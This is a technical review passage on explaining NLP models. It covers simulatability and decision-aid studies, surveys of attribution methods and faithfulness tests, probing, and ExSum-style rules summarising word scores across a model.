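LIME did best on the deletion test but did not help the BERT student. Attention weights helped both students most, though this does not establish that they are faithful. The teacher was right on 93.5% of reviews, so any method that marks words expressing an opinion will help a student learn the task, and therefore imitate the teacher, even if the teacher relied on other words. In a separate experiment without a teacher model, passages highlighted by people raised a student's accuracy at predicting human labels from 75.5% to 81.5%.

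Pruthi and colleagues also ran a version of their student-model experiment with 30 crowd workers. Each worker studied 40 reviews with explanations and then predicted the model's output for 20 more. Average accuracy was 68% with LIME, 69% with attention weights and 75% with random words. None of the differences was significant, and the methods did not rank as they had with the student models.

Language models are also poor substitutes for people. In Hong and Roth's study, explanations from GPT-4 and two other models raised accuracy on average by about 30 points for a weaker language model and about 15 for a stronger one, compared with two points for people. The choice of substitute can change the conclusion. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) found that when a template was used to put attribution scores into words, gains measured by a language-model judge did not carry over to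 student models. In *Would this change your answer?*, models trained to explain themselves helped weak simulators but misled strong ones, because their explanations were specific, confident and often wrong.

### Decisions made with a model's advice

Many early decision studies found that explanations improved people's accuracy. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, point out that in these studies the model alone was more accurate than the people using it. On fake hotel reviews, for example, people alone were right 51% of the time, people with the model 75%, and the model alone 87%. Anything that made people follow the model more often would have improved their accuracy, though using the model's answers alone would have been more accurate still.

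Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the model were about equally accurate. Crowd workers judged 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews, or answered 20 questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The model was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. About 100 people took part in each condition. Workers judging reviews earned money for each correct decision and a bonus if their accuracy exceeded 90%, which they could not achieve by copying the model.

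Some people worked alone, and others saw the model's answer and its confidence. The remaining groups also received one of these explanations:

- support for the predicted answer only;
- support for the two most likely answers;
- an adaptive version, which supported the second answer only when the model's confidence was low.

For reviews, the support was words highlighted by LIME, and another group saw an adaptive version with phrases that a researcher had chosen. For the LSAT, the support was short arguments that the researchers adapted from a preparation book or wrote themselves.

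On beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time on their own, 89% when they saw the model's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlights for the predicted answer. No explanation made people significantly more accurate than the answer and confidence alone in any task. The beer review sample was large enough to rule out a gain of more than about one percentage point from adding those highlights.

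The average hides two opposite effects. If the model is right in a share $p$ of cases, and people decide correctly in a share $a$ of those cases and a share $r$ of the others, their overall accuracy is

$$p\,a + (1-p)\,r .$$

On beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining the predicted answer raised $a$ but lowered $r$. People accepted more of the model's answers, whether or not they were right. Accepting a wrong answer is called over-reliance. On book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the model was wrong. Most of the model's mistakes there were on reviews that people found easy, which may have taught them to be wary.

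### Written reasons and highlights from large language models

More fluent explanations have not stopped people from following a model when it is wrong. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to predict incomes or whether students would pass a course, with advice from GPT-4o. People were no more accurate when GPT-4o gave written reasons, neutral or persuasive, than when it gave only its prediction. They followed the model more often when it gave neutral reasons, and much of the increase came from cases in which it was wrong.

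In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) also found that explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. Their 308 participants answered difficult factual and other objective questions. Self-contradictory explanations and links to sources both reduced reliance on wrong answers. Visible contradictions are therefore useful to readers, although a developer might want to remove them.

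Highlights can save people time but make them miss more errors. *HoT* (2025) describes prompting models to highlight the facts in a question and the parts of the answer that use them. In the study, 63 students judged whether such answers were correct, with or without the highlights. Highlights cut the average time from 62 to 47 seconds. They raised accuracy on correct answers from 79% to 84%, but lowered it on wrong answers from 72% to 55%. By the formula above, they would improve overall accuracy only if the model were right more than about 75% of the time, and people would still miss more of its errors. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that marking the tokens a model is unsure about increased agreement with the model without helping people detect errors.

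*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest positive result. In the study, 80 students answered ten hard LSAT questions, chosen so that ChatGPT-5 was right on six. Their accuracy was 48.5% when they saw only ChatGPT-5's answer, 55.5% with the expert explanations from the earlier LSAT study, and 72.5% with ChatGPT-5's own reasons. Compared with the answer alone, ChatGPT-5's reasons raised the share of its right answers that students accepted ($a$) from 62.5% to 89.2%, and the share of its errors that they caught ($r$) from 27.5% to 47.5%. About two thirds of the gain in accuracy came from accepting more right answers.

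The result needs to be replicated, because each group had only 20 people and the paper gives identical test statistics for accuracy and for recovery from errors, which is probably a mistake. The benefit also depended on the task. In another experiment by Cohen and colleagues, which used visual puzzles, seeing the model's answer raised people's accuracy from 37% to 50%. When an explanation was added, accuracy was 49%, but people were more confident. A verbal explanation may be harder to check against a pattern of shapes than against an LSAT question.

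None of these decision studies shows that the written reasons were faithful. Kim and colleagues note that such text describes why an answer is supposed to be correct, which may not be why the model produced it.

### Why the gains are small

Unfaithful scores are one possible reason, since people can't learn how a model works from a wrong account of it. But this would not explain why the researcher's highlights, which weren't meant to describe the model, were no better or worse for decisions than LIME's, or why attention weights helped student models but not people. A likely reason for the latter is that the student models had to learn which words express an opinion, whereas people already knew. Explanations may have helped more on census data because people have less idea of how a model weighs age against education. Another possible reason is that the same features describe every person in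 the census data, whereas a score for "bittersweet" is little help with a review that doesn't contain the word.

People can also misread accurate scores. Hase and Bansal give the example of "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events", which the model classified as positive. Replacing "bittersweet" with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid" changed the prediction to negative. The anchor was "bittersweet", but an anchor does not imply that removing its words would change the prediction. LIME gave all three replaced words scores below 0.04, which wrongly suggested that the edit would make no difference. After seeing explanations, people made only 7 correct predictions out of 13.

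Some tasks leave little room for improvement. When Hong and Roth changed only a word or added a fact to a question, people were right 76% to 82% of the time without an explanation. But easy tasks can't be the whole reason explanations don't reliably help, because the same thing happened in studies that included many of the model's mistakes.

The small number of examples is a more serious limitation in simulatability tests. Participants in the forward test had to remember what they had learned from 16 inputs, which some found difficult. The BERT student needed 1,000 reviews to gain 2.4 points from the best method. Such studies are therefore weak evidence that explanations cannot teach people about a model. But a lack of examples cannot explain the beer-review result, because those participants saw an explanation with every decision.

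### What ratings measure

Asking people to rate explanations is cheaper than testing them, but the ratings measure only plausibility, which is how well an explanation fits the reasons the raters would expect. As Pruthi and colleagues argue, raters cannot judge whether an explanation reflects the model's computation, because they see only the text, the output and the explanation.

Hase and Bansal asked participants to rate explanations on a seven-point scale in answer to the question "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it ..." The composite was among the highest-rated methods but did not reliably improve participants' predictions. On film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points, so the ratings may have been unrelated to usefulness.

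People's ratings of explanations do not predict better decisions. On beer reviews, 53% of people found Bansal and colleagues' adaptive highlights useful and 38% found LIME's useful, but decision accuracy did not differ significantly between the two. The researchers had chosen LIME and their model partly because human judges ranked that combination highest, so they had selected the explanations partly for plausibility before the study began.

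## How the surveys classify and compare the methods

Each experiment described so far compared a few methods on a few models. Surveys cover many more methods and show how the field has classified and tested them, but they don't establish which one is best.

### Fifty papers from seven years

*A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing* (Danilevsky, Qian and colleagues, 2020) classified 50 papers from the main language-processing conferences of the preceding seven years, with at least two reviewers assessing each paper. Forty-six of the papers were local, meaning they explained single predictions rather than the whole model, partly because the survey looked for explanations that justify predictions. Of these, 35 were self-explaining, with the explanation coming from the prediction process itself, and 11 were post-hoc, with the explanation requiring extra work afterwards.

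Feature scoring was the most common technique, used in 29 papers. Another eight papers fitted a surrogate, seven produced rules or programs, three used similar examples, and three showed the steps that led to the answer.

Evaluation was weak. Of the 50 papers, 32 either had no standardized evaluation or only discussed examples informally. Twelve papers compared explanations with reference answers, and nine asked between one and 25 people to judge them.

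Danilevsky and colleagues also found that many explanations covered only part of how a model reached its output. One system for math word problems showed the arithmetic operations that led to its answer, but not how it derived those operations from the text. The operations alone might be enough for an engineer but not for a student. Another system added a written account of the reasoning behind its formulas.

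### The same methods under different headings

Later surveys sorted the methods differently. In *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021) arranged them in a grid. One axis is the form of the explanation, from highlighted words to general rules. The other is the information a method needs, from the model's outputs alone to full access to the model. They argue that more abstract explanations are usually easier to understand but may reflect the model less closely. They also place class explanations between local and global ones. Their example is a study that traced GPT-2's association of occupations such as nursing with one gender to particular attention heads.

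*Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) reviews over 110 methods and sorts them by where the explanation comes from. Luo and colleagues group methods into three families: input features, written explanations and probing, which tests what information a model's internal vectors contain.

The table shows how each survey classifies six methods. CAGE, by Rajani and colleagues, is a language model trained on human explanations to write reasons for answers to commonsense questions.

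| Method | Danilevsky and colleagues | Luo and colleagues | Madsen and colleagues | Lyu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | Feature importance, post-hoc or self-explaining | Input features | Input features, using gradients | Backpropagation |
| LIME | Surrogate model, post-hoc | Input features | Input features, using outputs and data | Counterfactual intervention |
| Attention weights | Feature importance, self-explaining | Input features | Input features, built-in | Internal structures, post-hoc |
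| Similar training examples | Example-driven | Left out | Similar examples | Similarity-based |
| CAGE | Surrogate model, self-explaining | Written explanations | Written explanations, post-hoc | Self-explanatory |
| Probing | Left out | A family of its own, treated as local | Linguistic information, global | Left out |

The disagreement over attention affects the counts from 2020. Of the 35 self-explaining papers, 22 scored features, often with attention weights. Under Lyu and colleagues' classification of attention as post-hoc, the papers that relied on attention weights would move from self-explaining to post-hoc.

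The surveys classify CAGE differently, partly because it has two versions. One writes the explanation before the answer, and the other is given the answer first. Madsen and colleagues classify the second. They note that the two versions produced nearly identical explanations, which makes them doubt that the explanations depend on the model's answer.

A method's category does not predict how well it works. All four surveys would put the L2 norm and the mean of a gradient in the same category. But when Bastings and colleagues tested both on BERT with planted shortcuts, the norm was nearly perfect, while the mean failed more than half the time.

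### Four criteria for an explanation

Luo and colleagues discuss the families in terms of four criteria:

- *Faithfulness* is how well the explanation reflects the model's decision process.
- *Stability* means that similar inputs receive similar explanations, unless the difference between the inputs matters for the task.
- *Comprehensibility* is whether the intended readers can understand the explanation. A doctor can follow medical terms that a patient cannot. (It is unrelated to comprehensiveness, the deletion measure.)
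- *Trustworthiness* is how much users trust the method. The survey treats it as another word for plausibility, so a trustworthy method in this sense may not deserve the trust.

Stability and faithfulness can conflict. Lyu and colleagues imagine a model that recognizes a cat by its body shape in one photograph and by its ears in a nearly identical one. Faithful explanations of the two predictions would have to differ, so Lyu and colleagues advise against using stability to test faithfulness, although stable explanations may be easier for people to understand.

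Written explanations also have a stability problem. If people explain the same cases in very different ways, a model trained on their explanations is unlikely to be more consistent than they are.

### Verdicts on input features

Luo and colleagues think well of extracted passages because researchers have designed them to be sufficient for the prediction and easy to read. They describe a refinement by Yu and colleagues, who added a third network that predicts the label from the words left out. The selector is trained to make this network fail. In "a superb and wonderful film", the selector can't choose only "superb", because the third network could still predict the label from "wonderful". The third network also makes it harder for the selector to signal the label through an irrelevant word. If the selector kept only "The" from "The film is not good", the third network could predict the label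 from "not good".

The favorable verdict needs some qualification. The predictor can still misuse the passage. Lyu and colleagues cite later work by Jacovi and Goldberg confirming that a predictor may respond to superficial patterns, such as how many words the selector kept. In experiments by Zhou, Booth and colleagues, models of this type sometimes selected uninformative words along with the planted cue.

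Luo and colleagues report doubts about the faithfulness of removal methods such as LIME when the altered texts differ too much from real ones. They also consider scattered single words hard to read, both in these methods' explanations and in those based on attention weights. They attribute the dispute over attention's faithfulness to conflicting definitions of "explanation".

The survey is harshest on gradients, LRP and DeepLIFT, which it says "hardly consider the faithfulness and the comprehensibility" of explanations. The complaint about comprehensibility is reasonable, since nothing in these methods makes the highlighted words form phrases. The claim about faithfulness is harder to defend, because Sundararajan and colleagues derived Integrated Gradients from explicit axioms, two of which the survey itself describes. In the deletion tests of Atanasova and colleagues, a gradient method also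 came first for all nine combinations of task and architecture.

Lyu and colleagues reach almost the opposite conclusion about gradient and propagation methods, calling them "faithfulness-driven by definition". But they add that researchers rarely tested these methods for faithfulness when introducing them. The earlier survey's criticism is fair if it refers to this lack of testing.

The earlier survey, by Luo and colleagues, also wrongly states that plain gradients do poorly on both sensitivity and implementation invariance. Gradients fail sensitivity, but they satisfy implementation invariance because two functions that agree everywhere have the same gradients. LRP and DeepLIFT can fail implementation invariance.

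### Two measures that disagree about LIME

Luo and colleagues cite an experiment in which two measures of faithfulness led to opposite conclusions about LIME on the same dataset. One was sufficiency. The other, based on work by Serrano and Smith, is the share of words that a tester has to remove, starting with the highest-scored, before the prediction changes.

An explanation can do well on sufficiency but badly on a measure that counts how many top-ranked words a tester must remove before the prediction changes. Suppose that either adjective in "a superb and wonderful film" is enough for a positive prediction, and an explanation ranks the words "superb", "film", "a", "and", "wonderful". The top word alone preserves the prediction, so the explanation does very well on sufficiency. But the prediction does not change until the tester has removed all five words, so the explanation does as badly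 as possible on the removal measure. Neither result is wrong, since an explanation can do well on sufficiency by ranking just enough of the evidence near the top, but must rank all of it there to do well on the removal measure.

### Verdicts on written explanations

Luo and colleagues rate written explanations as extremely comprehensible because anyone can read them. They also rate these explanations as somewhat faithful, based on a study by Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith. That study tested whether noise affects the label and the explanation to a similar degree, and whether the input words that matter for the label also matter for the explanation.

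Lyu and colleagues accept both tests as sanity checks but point out that the second uses gradients to decide which words matter. The earlier survey therefore relies on a type of method whose faithfulness it criticizes elsewhere. A false explanation could also pass the second check. For example, a model might use "not good" both to choose a negative label and to write that the reviewer disliked the acting. The same words would matter for the label and the explanation, even though the stated reason was invented.

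More recent experiments are less encouraging. Most of the leading models tested by Zhou, Sang and colleagues did not report the influence of most of the suggestions that had affected their answers. These models are much newer than those in the survey, so the results don't contradict the earlier study, but they show that its findings can't be assumed to hold for today's chatbots.

Measuring the quality of written explanations is also difficult. Researchers often score them by their overlap with human ones, using machine translation measures such as BLEU, so a valid explanation in different words scores badly. The human explanations are themselves a doubtful standard. Luo and colleagues cite Carton and colleagues, who found that human explanations in several datasets did poorly on sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

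### Probing

Probing starts from a question about what a model has learned, such as whether it distinguishes nouns from verbs. Researchers run the model on many sentences and save the internal vector $h$ for each word. They then train a small classifier, the probe, to predict the word's part of speech from the vector alone:

$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}(W h + b) .$$

Training changes only $W$ and $b$, not the model. If the probe labels new words accurately, the vectors contain information about parts of speech. Researchers can repeat this for every layer to find where the information is. Shi and colleagues did this with translation models and found detailed grammatical information about words in the lower layers and more abstract information in the higher ones.

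A probe's high accuracy can mislead, because the probe may have learned the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang therefore proposed a control task that gives each word an arbitrary label, so "film" might always be in class 3 and "good" in class 7. A probe can do well on this task only by memorizing words. Its selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe with 97% on the real task and 92% on the control would have a selectivity of only five points.

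Hewitt and Liang found that most probes, including linear ones, had so many parameters that they could memorize. Pimentel and colleagues object to restricting probes to prevent this. They argue that a complex probe cannot add information that the vectors lack, so the most accurate probe gives the best estimate of the information they contain. Voita and Titov propose a compromise that measures both a probe's accuracy and how complex the probe must be to reach it.

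Even a perfect probe shows only that information is present. Lyu and colleagues cite a study by Ravichander and colleagues in which models encoded the tense and number of words even though neither helped with the task. Luo and colleagues consider probing fairly faithful to the contents of the vectors but less faithful to the model's predictions. They also consider it reasonably stable for a given model, trustworthy only with careful experimental design, and hard for non-specialists to understand.

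### Whether probing is local

Luo and colleagues' own definition requires a local method to explain a specific decision. Probing does not meet it, because a probe's accuracy over thousands of words describes the model in general, so Madsen and colleagues are right to classify probing as global. Lyu and colleagues set probing aside because their survey covers why a model makes a prediction, while probing concerns what information a model encodes.

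Researchers can turn a probe into a local test by changing the information it detects. Ravfogel and colleagues gave a model the sentence "The man that they see … here", where the missing verb should be "is", to agree with "man". If the blank were inside the clause "that they see", the model would be more likely to choose "are" because of "they". They altered the model's internal vectors so that a probe would place the blank inside that clause, and "are" became more likely relative to "is". The model had therefore used information about whether the blank was inside the clause to choose the verb. Lyu and colleagues classify this technique as a counterfactual intervention, in the same family as LIME.

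Madsen and colleagues also describe behavioral probes, which test a model with designed inputs and need no extra classifier. McCoy and colleagues wrote sentence pairs with misleading word overlap, such as "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor". BERT was 83% accurate on an ordinary test of whether one sentence implies another, but only 17%, 5% and 17% accurate on three types of misleading pair. These results reveal a shortcut that highlighted words would not make clear, but they describe a tendency over many inputs, so this kind of explanation is also global.

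### Which tests of faithfulness to trust

Lyu and colleagues sort tests of faithfulness into six types and recommend three of them. The first recommended type checks whether a method satisfies axioms. The second checks whether the model's outputs can be predicted from its explanations, either directly or with the help of another model. The third uses planted answers or transparent models. They warn that a method can pass such tests and still be unfaithful.

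They do not recommend deletion tests, partly because these tests treat a removal method as the truth. Removal methods have their own weaknesses, including hindsight bias, which Lyu and colleagues take from De Cao and colleagues. Suppose someone explains a reading-comprehension model by deleting everything in a paragraph except the answer to a question. The model will then return the answer, but this does not show that it ignored the rest of the paragraph when it first found the answer.

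They also reject implementation invariance as a requirement, because two models can give the same output for every input and still work in different ways. This argument is convincing for explanations of a model's reasoning, but the requirement makes more sense for scores that only describe how the output depends on the input.

Lyu and colleagues do not say which family of methods is most faithful, because methods within each family vary too much. Some of their judgments on individual methods are based on weak evidence. They describe LRP and DeepLIFT as more faithful than earlier methods based on deletion tests, which they do not recommend using. They report that anchors helped people predict a model's decisions better than LIME did, but in Hase and Bansal's later study, neither method reliably helped people predict a text classifier's output.

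### The mathematical survey of 2026

Sarpong and Commey's survey has a narrower scope. It covers word scores and similar attributions but not counterfactual edits or explanations by example. Of the 105 works in their corpus, 56 introduce methods, 26 study axioms, 20 concern evaluation and 15 document failures, with some works counted in more than one role. They publish their search terms, but they chose works for their place in the mathematical classification and did not aim for complete coverage. The survey appeared in July 2026, but the searches ended in April 2025 and, with one exception, covered work up to the end of 2024.

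They propose a ten-item checklist for studies that report attributions. Researchers using it would state the assumptions behind their scores, including the five choices described earlier, such as the baseline and the path. Stating these assumptions would have made several published comparisons easier to interpret, since "Integrated Gradients" gave very different results on BERT with a zero baseline and with a mask baseline. Studies of text should also report how they turned each word's gradient vector into one score, which is not among the five choices.

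The survey sometimes overstates the findings of other work. Sarpong and Commey conclude from the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues that disagreement among methods is mathematically unavoidable. The theorem limits what users can infer from complete and linear scores, but it does not imply that two methods must disagree. Sarpong and Commey's description would better fit the theorem of Caraker and colleagues about rankings.

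They also summarize the results of Krishna and colleagues as a median rank correlation below 0.5 across six methods and four tasks. Agreement varied widely with the kind of data and the pair of methods, which a single median does not show.

### What a narrative survey can establish

These are all narrative surveys, which organize the literature without combining its results statistically. Such surveys are good evidence of which methods exist and what researchers have neglected. For example, researchers can establish that 32 of 50 papers lacked a formal evaluation without agreeing on how to measure faithfulness. Surveys can also clarify vocabulary. Lyu and colleagues point out that "saliency methods" often means gradient methods, although the term describes only the form of the explanation and LIME produces scores of the same form.

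A survey of this kind cannot show which method is best, because the studies it describes used different models, datasets and measures. Counting favorable results would not help, since many come from the researchers who invented the method. Madsen and colleagues give no quantitative comparison because they know of no unified and principled benchmark. They also warn that their illustrations are fictional and often show the best case, so a clear highlight in an illustration is not evidence that the method would produce one.

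Surveys also change details when they simplify methods. Madsen and colleagues give a formula for LIME that uses logistic regression and omits the distance weights, whereas Ribeiro and colleagues minimized a weighted squared error. In the running example, those weights can determine whether "good" gets a positive or a negative score. The original paper is therefore a safer source for implementing a method.

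### From classifiers to generative models

The earlier surveys mostly describe models that choose from a fixed set of answers. In 2024, Lyu and colleagues found that most methods still targeted such tasks, and questioned how gradients could explain a long text with no single output.

Methods for producing written reasons changed more. The systems in the 2020 survey learned to write free-form reasons from human examples, whereas a large model needs only a prompt. Lyu and colleagues describe several ways to prompt for reasoning. A model can write its steps and answer together, write several versions and take the most common answer, or divide the question into smaller ones. When the steps are in ordinary language, nothing guarantees that the answer follows from them.

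One solution is to have the model write its steps as a computer program, which separate software then runs to get the answer. Lyu and colleagues developed such a system themselves. The program is a faithful account of how the software calculated the answer, but it doesn't explain why the model wrote that program. If the model misreads "48 eggs" as "84 eggs", the program will show the wrong number but not the reason for the mistake.

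Surveys of large language models also focus more on the models' internal workings. The 2024 primer by Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues separates methods that find which inputs or components produced an output from methods that decode the information in internal vectors. Word scores belong to the first group and probing to the second. The 2025 survey by Atakishiyev and colleagues covers local explanations and mechanistic interpretability, the effort to work out the algorithms inside a model.

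The older view persists in the mathematical survey, where Sarpong and Commey define the target as a single number, such as a class score, and treat it as given. For a chatbot's answer, someone has to choose that number first, and in Nguyen's experiment different targets produced clearly different rankings of the same words. A study of a generative model should therefore report its target and which parts of the text could receive scores, as well as the five choices.

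## From explanations of single outputs to knowledge of the whole model

Someone who reads the word scores for one film review usually wants to know how the model will treat other reviews. If "memorable" has a high score, they may conclude that the model relies on strongly positive words in general. Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022) argue in *EXSUM* that people always generalize in this way. A developer who finds that an X-ray classifier relied on a hospital's watermark will suspect that it does so for every image with the watermark. A doctor who studies the explanations of an accurate cancer detector hopes to apply what they show to new patients.

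One correct answer is very weak evidence that a model is accurate, because a model that guesses at random will classify half of all positive reviews correctly. Developers therefore count correct answers over a whole test set and can report, for example, that a model is right on 97.6% of positive reviews. Zhou and colleagues knew of no similar count for claims about which words a model relies on.

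### Why faithful explanations can still mislead

A few explanations can easily give the wrong impression of a model, even if each one is faithful. A pattern that holds in only 74% of cases has about a 5% chance of holding in all of ten randomly chosen explanations. When Zhou and colleagues first looked through explanations of film reviews, they found several in which an actor's or director's name had a positive score, so they wrote a rule that names count in a film's favor. Across more reviews, the scores of names were mostly just small, with about 90% between −0.06 and 0.1. The risk is greater when people choose examples because they are clear or surprising.

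A word's effect also depends on its context. In the running example, "good" counts in the film's favor when "not" is absent and against it when "not" is present, so a correct score from one sentence doesn't show what the word does in general.

Readers may also misunderstand what a score measures. Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, give the example of a model that switches between two formulas:

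$$f = \begin{cases} x_1 + x_2 & \text{if } x_6 \le 0, \\ x_3 + x_4 & \text{if } x_6 > 0. \end{cases}$$

Suppose the features are independent and spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the input has a negative $x_6$, with $x_1 = 0.2$ and $x_3 = 0.8$. The model uses $x_1$ and ignores $x_3$, yet the Shapley value is 0.15 for $x_1$ and 0.20 for $x_3$, because the calculation includes orders in which $x_6$ is still unknown and the second formula applies half the time.

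A feature that the model never uses gets a Shapley value of 0 when the features are independent, so Amoukou and Brunel's conclusion that Shapley values give importance to irrelevant features is too broad. But a reader would be wrong to take the 0.20 to mean that the model relied on $x_3$ for this input.

### Writing a pattern as a rule

ExSum, short for "explanation summary", makes it possible to check such patterns. Each rule has two parts. The applicability function $a$ picks out the words that the rule covers, and the behavior function $b$ gives the range in which their scores should fall. Let $u$ be a word drawn by choosing a random text and then a random word in it, and let $e(u)$ be its score. Zhou and colleagues define three measures:

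$$\text{coverage} = \Pr[a(u) = 1], \qquad \text{validity} = \Pr[e(u) \in b(u) \mid a(u) = 1],$$

$$\text{sharpness} = \mathbb{E}\big[1 - P_E(b(u)) \mid a(u) = 1\big] .$$

Coverage is the share of words that the rule applies to, and validity is the share of those words whose scores fall in the range it predicts. $P_E(b(u))$ is the share of all word scores that fall in the predicted range, so a rule is sharper when this share is smaller. A rule that predicts any score from −1 to 1 is always valid but has no sharpness. The full definition of sharpness leaves the word's own score out of the range, so that a rule can predict a very common score, such as exactly 0, without losing sharpness.

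Zhou and colleagues applied this to a RoBERTa model that classified film reviews, rescaling the SHAP scores so that the largest had magnitude 1. In one review, "memorable" scored 0.48. Because the dataset includes human ratings of how positive each word is, a reader might generalize from this score to a precise rule that words rated more positive than "memorable", such as "flawless" and "charming", score between 0.48 and 1.

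This rule covers 1.6% of words and holds for only 3.1% of them. Its sharpness is 99.8%, since 0.2% of all words score that high, and strongly positive words are about 15 times as likely as the average word to do so. Zhou and colleagues had to widen the range to between −0.01 and 1 to make the rule valid about 90% of the time. About 71% of all word scores fall in that range, so the rule now implies little more than that strongly positive words seldom count against a film.

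In the same review, "for" scored −0.02, which suggests that the model ignores stop words, common words such as "the" and "of" that carry little meaning. But only 64% of stop words scored between −0.05 and 0.05, and their scores leaned positive. SHAP masks words to score them, and Zhou and colleagues found that the model rated sentences more negatively when masking stop words made them ungrammatical. A high score for "the" may therefore reflect the damage that masking it does to the grammar.

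### Learning from 30 explanations

Zhou and colleagues also simulated three ways people might draw conclusions from 1, 10 or 30 explanations. A belief-guided reader expects positive words to have above-average scores and stop words to have scores near zero, and adjusts these expectations to the examples. A reader without such beliefs uses the range that contains the middle 90% of the observed scores. A very cautious reader forms a separate range for each word, extending 0.03 beyond that word's observed scores. The table shows the average validity of these readers' conclusions on new reviews when the examples were chosen at random.

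| Way of generalizing | 1 explanation | 10 explanations | 30 explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about positive words | 63% | 71% | 66% |
| Beliefs about stop words | 58% | 56% | 57% |
| Observed range, positive words | 45% | 75% | 82% |
| Observed range, stop words | 73% | 84% | 86% |
| Separate range for each word | 41% | 68% | 78% |

More examples hardly helped the belief-guided reader because the beliefs were wrong. After 30 reviews, the word-by-word approach needed more than 500 rules and still covered only 51% of the words in new reviews. These readers were formulas, and people might generalize better or worse.

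### A summary with nine rules

Zhou and colleagues then used 300 sentences to write a fuller summary, aiming for 90% validity. When several rules apply to a word, a fixed order of precedence determines which one counts.

| Words covered | Predicted range | Coverage | Validity | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | −1 to 0.002 | 1.2% | 89.5% | 65.1% |
| Strongly negative adjectives | −1 to −0.06 | 3.2% | 91.6% | 83.5% |
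| Strongly positive words | 0.01 to 1 | 5.1% | 91.9% | 40.0% |
| Other strongly negative words | −1 to −0.01 | 1.2% | 89.9% | 71.4% |
| Names of people | −0.06 to 0.1 | 2.4% | 90.9% | 28.4% |
| Stop words | −0.07 to 0.12 on average | 47.5% | 90.8% | 23.5% |
| Words without sentiment | −0.15 to 0.15 | 17.1% | 90.0% | 15.6% |
| Weakly positive words | −0.11 to 1 | 15.4% | 91.2% | 11.3% |
| Weakly negative words | −1 to 0.05 | 5.7% | 91.7% | 31.4% |

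On 1,910 new sentences, the summary covered every word, with a validity of 89.4% and a sharpness of 26.2%. This result is modest, because a randomly chosen score would have fallen in the predicted range about 74% of the time.

Some of the rules are still informative. Words such as "not" almost always scored negative, whatever the sentiment of the word they modified. The ranges for negative words were also narrower than those for positive words, which suggests that the model treats a negative word as stronger evidence.

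The rules describe SHAP scores, and Zhou and colleagues did not test whether those scores were faithful to this model. The wide ranges could come from the model, from SHAP or from the choice of word categories. Zhou and colleagues suggest that single-word scores may be too limited for a precise summary because they cannot show interactions between words. Writing the rules also took about three hours.

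### Detecting paraphrases

The second test used LIME scores for a BERT model that judged whether two questions meant the same thing. A word's importance in this task depends on whether the other question contains it, so Zhou and colleagues wrote a rule with a moving range, in which a word that appears in both questions should have about the same score in each. When the model predicted "not a paraphrase", a margin of 0.07 was enough for 90% validity, but when it predicted "paraphrase", the margin had to be 0.18.

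Words that appeared in only one question showed a similar difference. When the model predicted "not a paraphrase", their scores usually lay between −0.35 and 0.01, so they mostly counted against a match, as they should. When it predicted "paraphrase", no range of scores reached 90% validity with even 10% sharpness. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the model predicts "not a paraphrase" by default, while a "paraphrase" prediction depends on all parts of both questions, whose importance varies from sentence to sentence.

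The full set of 11 rules had a validity of 90.0% and a sharpness of 29.1% on about 40,000 new pairs. An automatic alternative predicted that each word's score would be close to its average. It needed more than 2,000 rules, which covered 82.3% of the words in new pairs and were correct for 84.4% of those. Averaging works even less well for images. Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021) note in *Best of both worlds* that a pixel's importance is limited to one image.

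### Automatic ways to combine explanations

Ribeiro and colleagues' submodular pick, part of LIME, chooses a small set of explanations for a person to read. It calculates each word's total importance over many texts, then looks for the set of texts whose important words have the highest combined importance. Once the set includes a review in which "superb" matters, adding another gives no further credit for that word, so the method tends to choose reviews with different important words.

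Submodular pick gives readers more variety but a less representative sample. In the word-by-word test by Zhou and colleagues, 30 reviews chosen this way led to ranges for 57% of the words in new reviews, compared with 51% for 30 random reviews. But the ranges were right only 73% of the time, compared with 78% for the random reviews, partly because submodular pick underrepresented common words.

Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues (2019), in *Global Explanations of Neural Networks*, also want to show how many inputs each explanation represents. Their method, GAM, sorts explanations into groups. It ignores the signs of the scores and rescales each explanation to add up to 1. If $w_i$ is the product of feature $i$'s shares in two explanations, the distance between the explanations can be

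$$\sum_{i<j} w_i w_j \,\big[\text{features } i \text{ and } j \text{ are in opposite order}\big] ,$$

so disagreements about important features count most. Each group's most central explanation then stands for the whole group.

Ibrahim and colleagues tested GAM on simulated data in which one feature determined the class in 75% of cases and another did in the rest. GAM found two groups with the right features, containing 72% and 28% of the cases. It ignores whether a feature counted for or against the verdict. This would be a drawback for sentiment, since GAM could group a review in which "good" supported the verdict with one in which "good" counted against it. GAM also assumes that every explanation scores the same features, but reviews contain different words.

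GLEAMS, which Visani, Stanzione and Garreau (2024) introduced in *GLEAMS*, divides up the inputs themselves. It runs the model on points spread evenly over all possible inputs and splits this space into boxes until a linear model fits well in each one. A local explanation is the list of coefficients for the box that contains the input. The global importance of feature $j$ is

$$I_j = \frac{1}{\mathrm{vol}(\mathcal{X})} \sum_R \mathrm{vol}(R)\, \big|\beta_j^R\big| ,$$

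where $\mathcal{X}$ is the whole space, $R$ is a box and $\beta_j^R$ is the feature's coefficient there. Users can therefore see how far each local explanation extends, which LIME doesn't show. But a large box counts heavily even if few real inputs fall in it.

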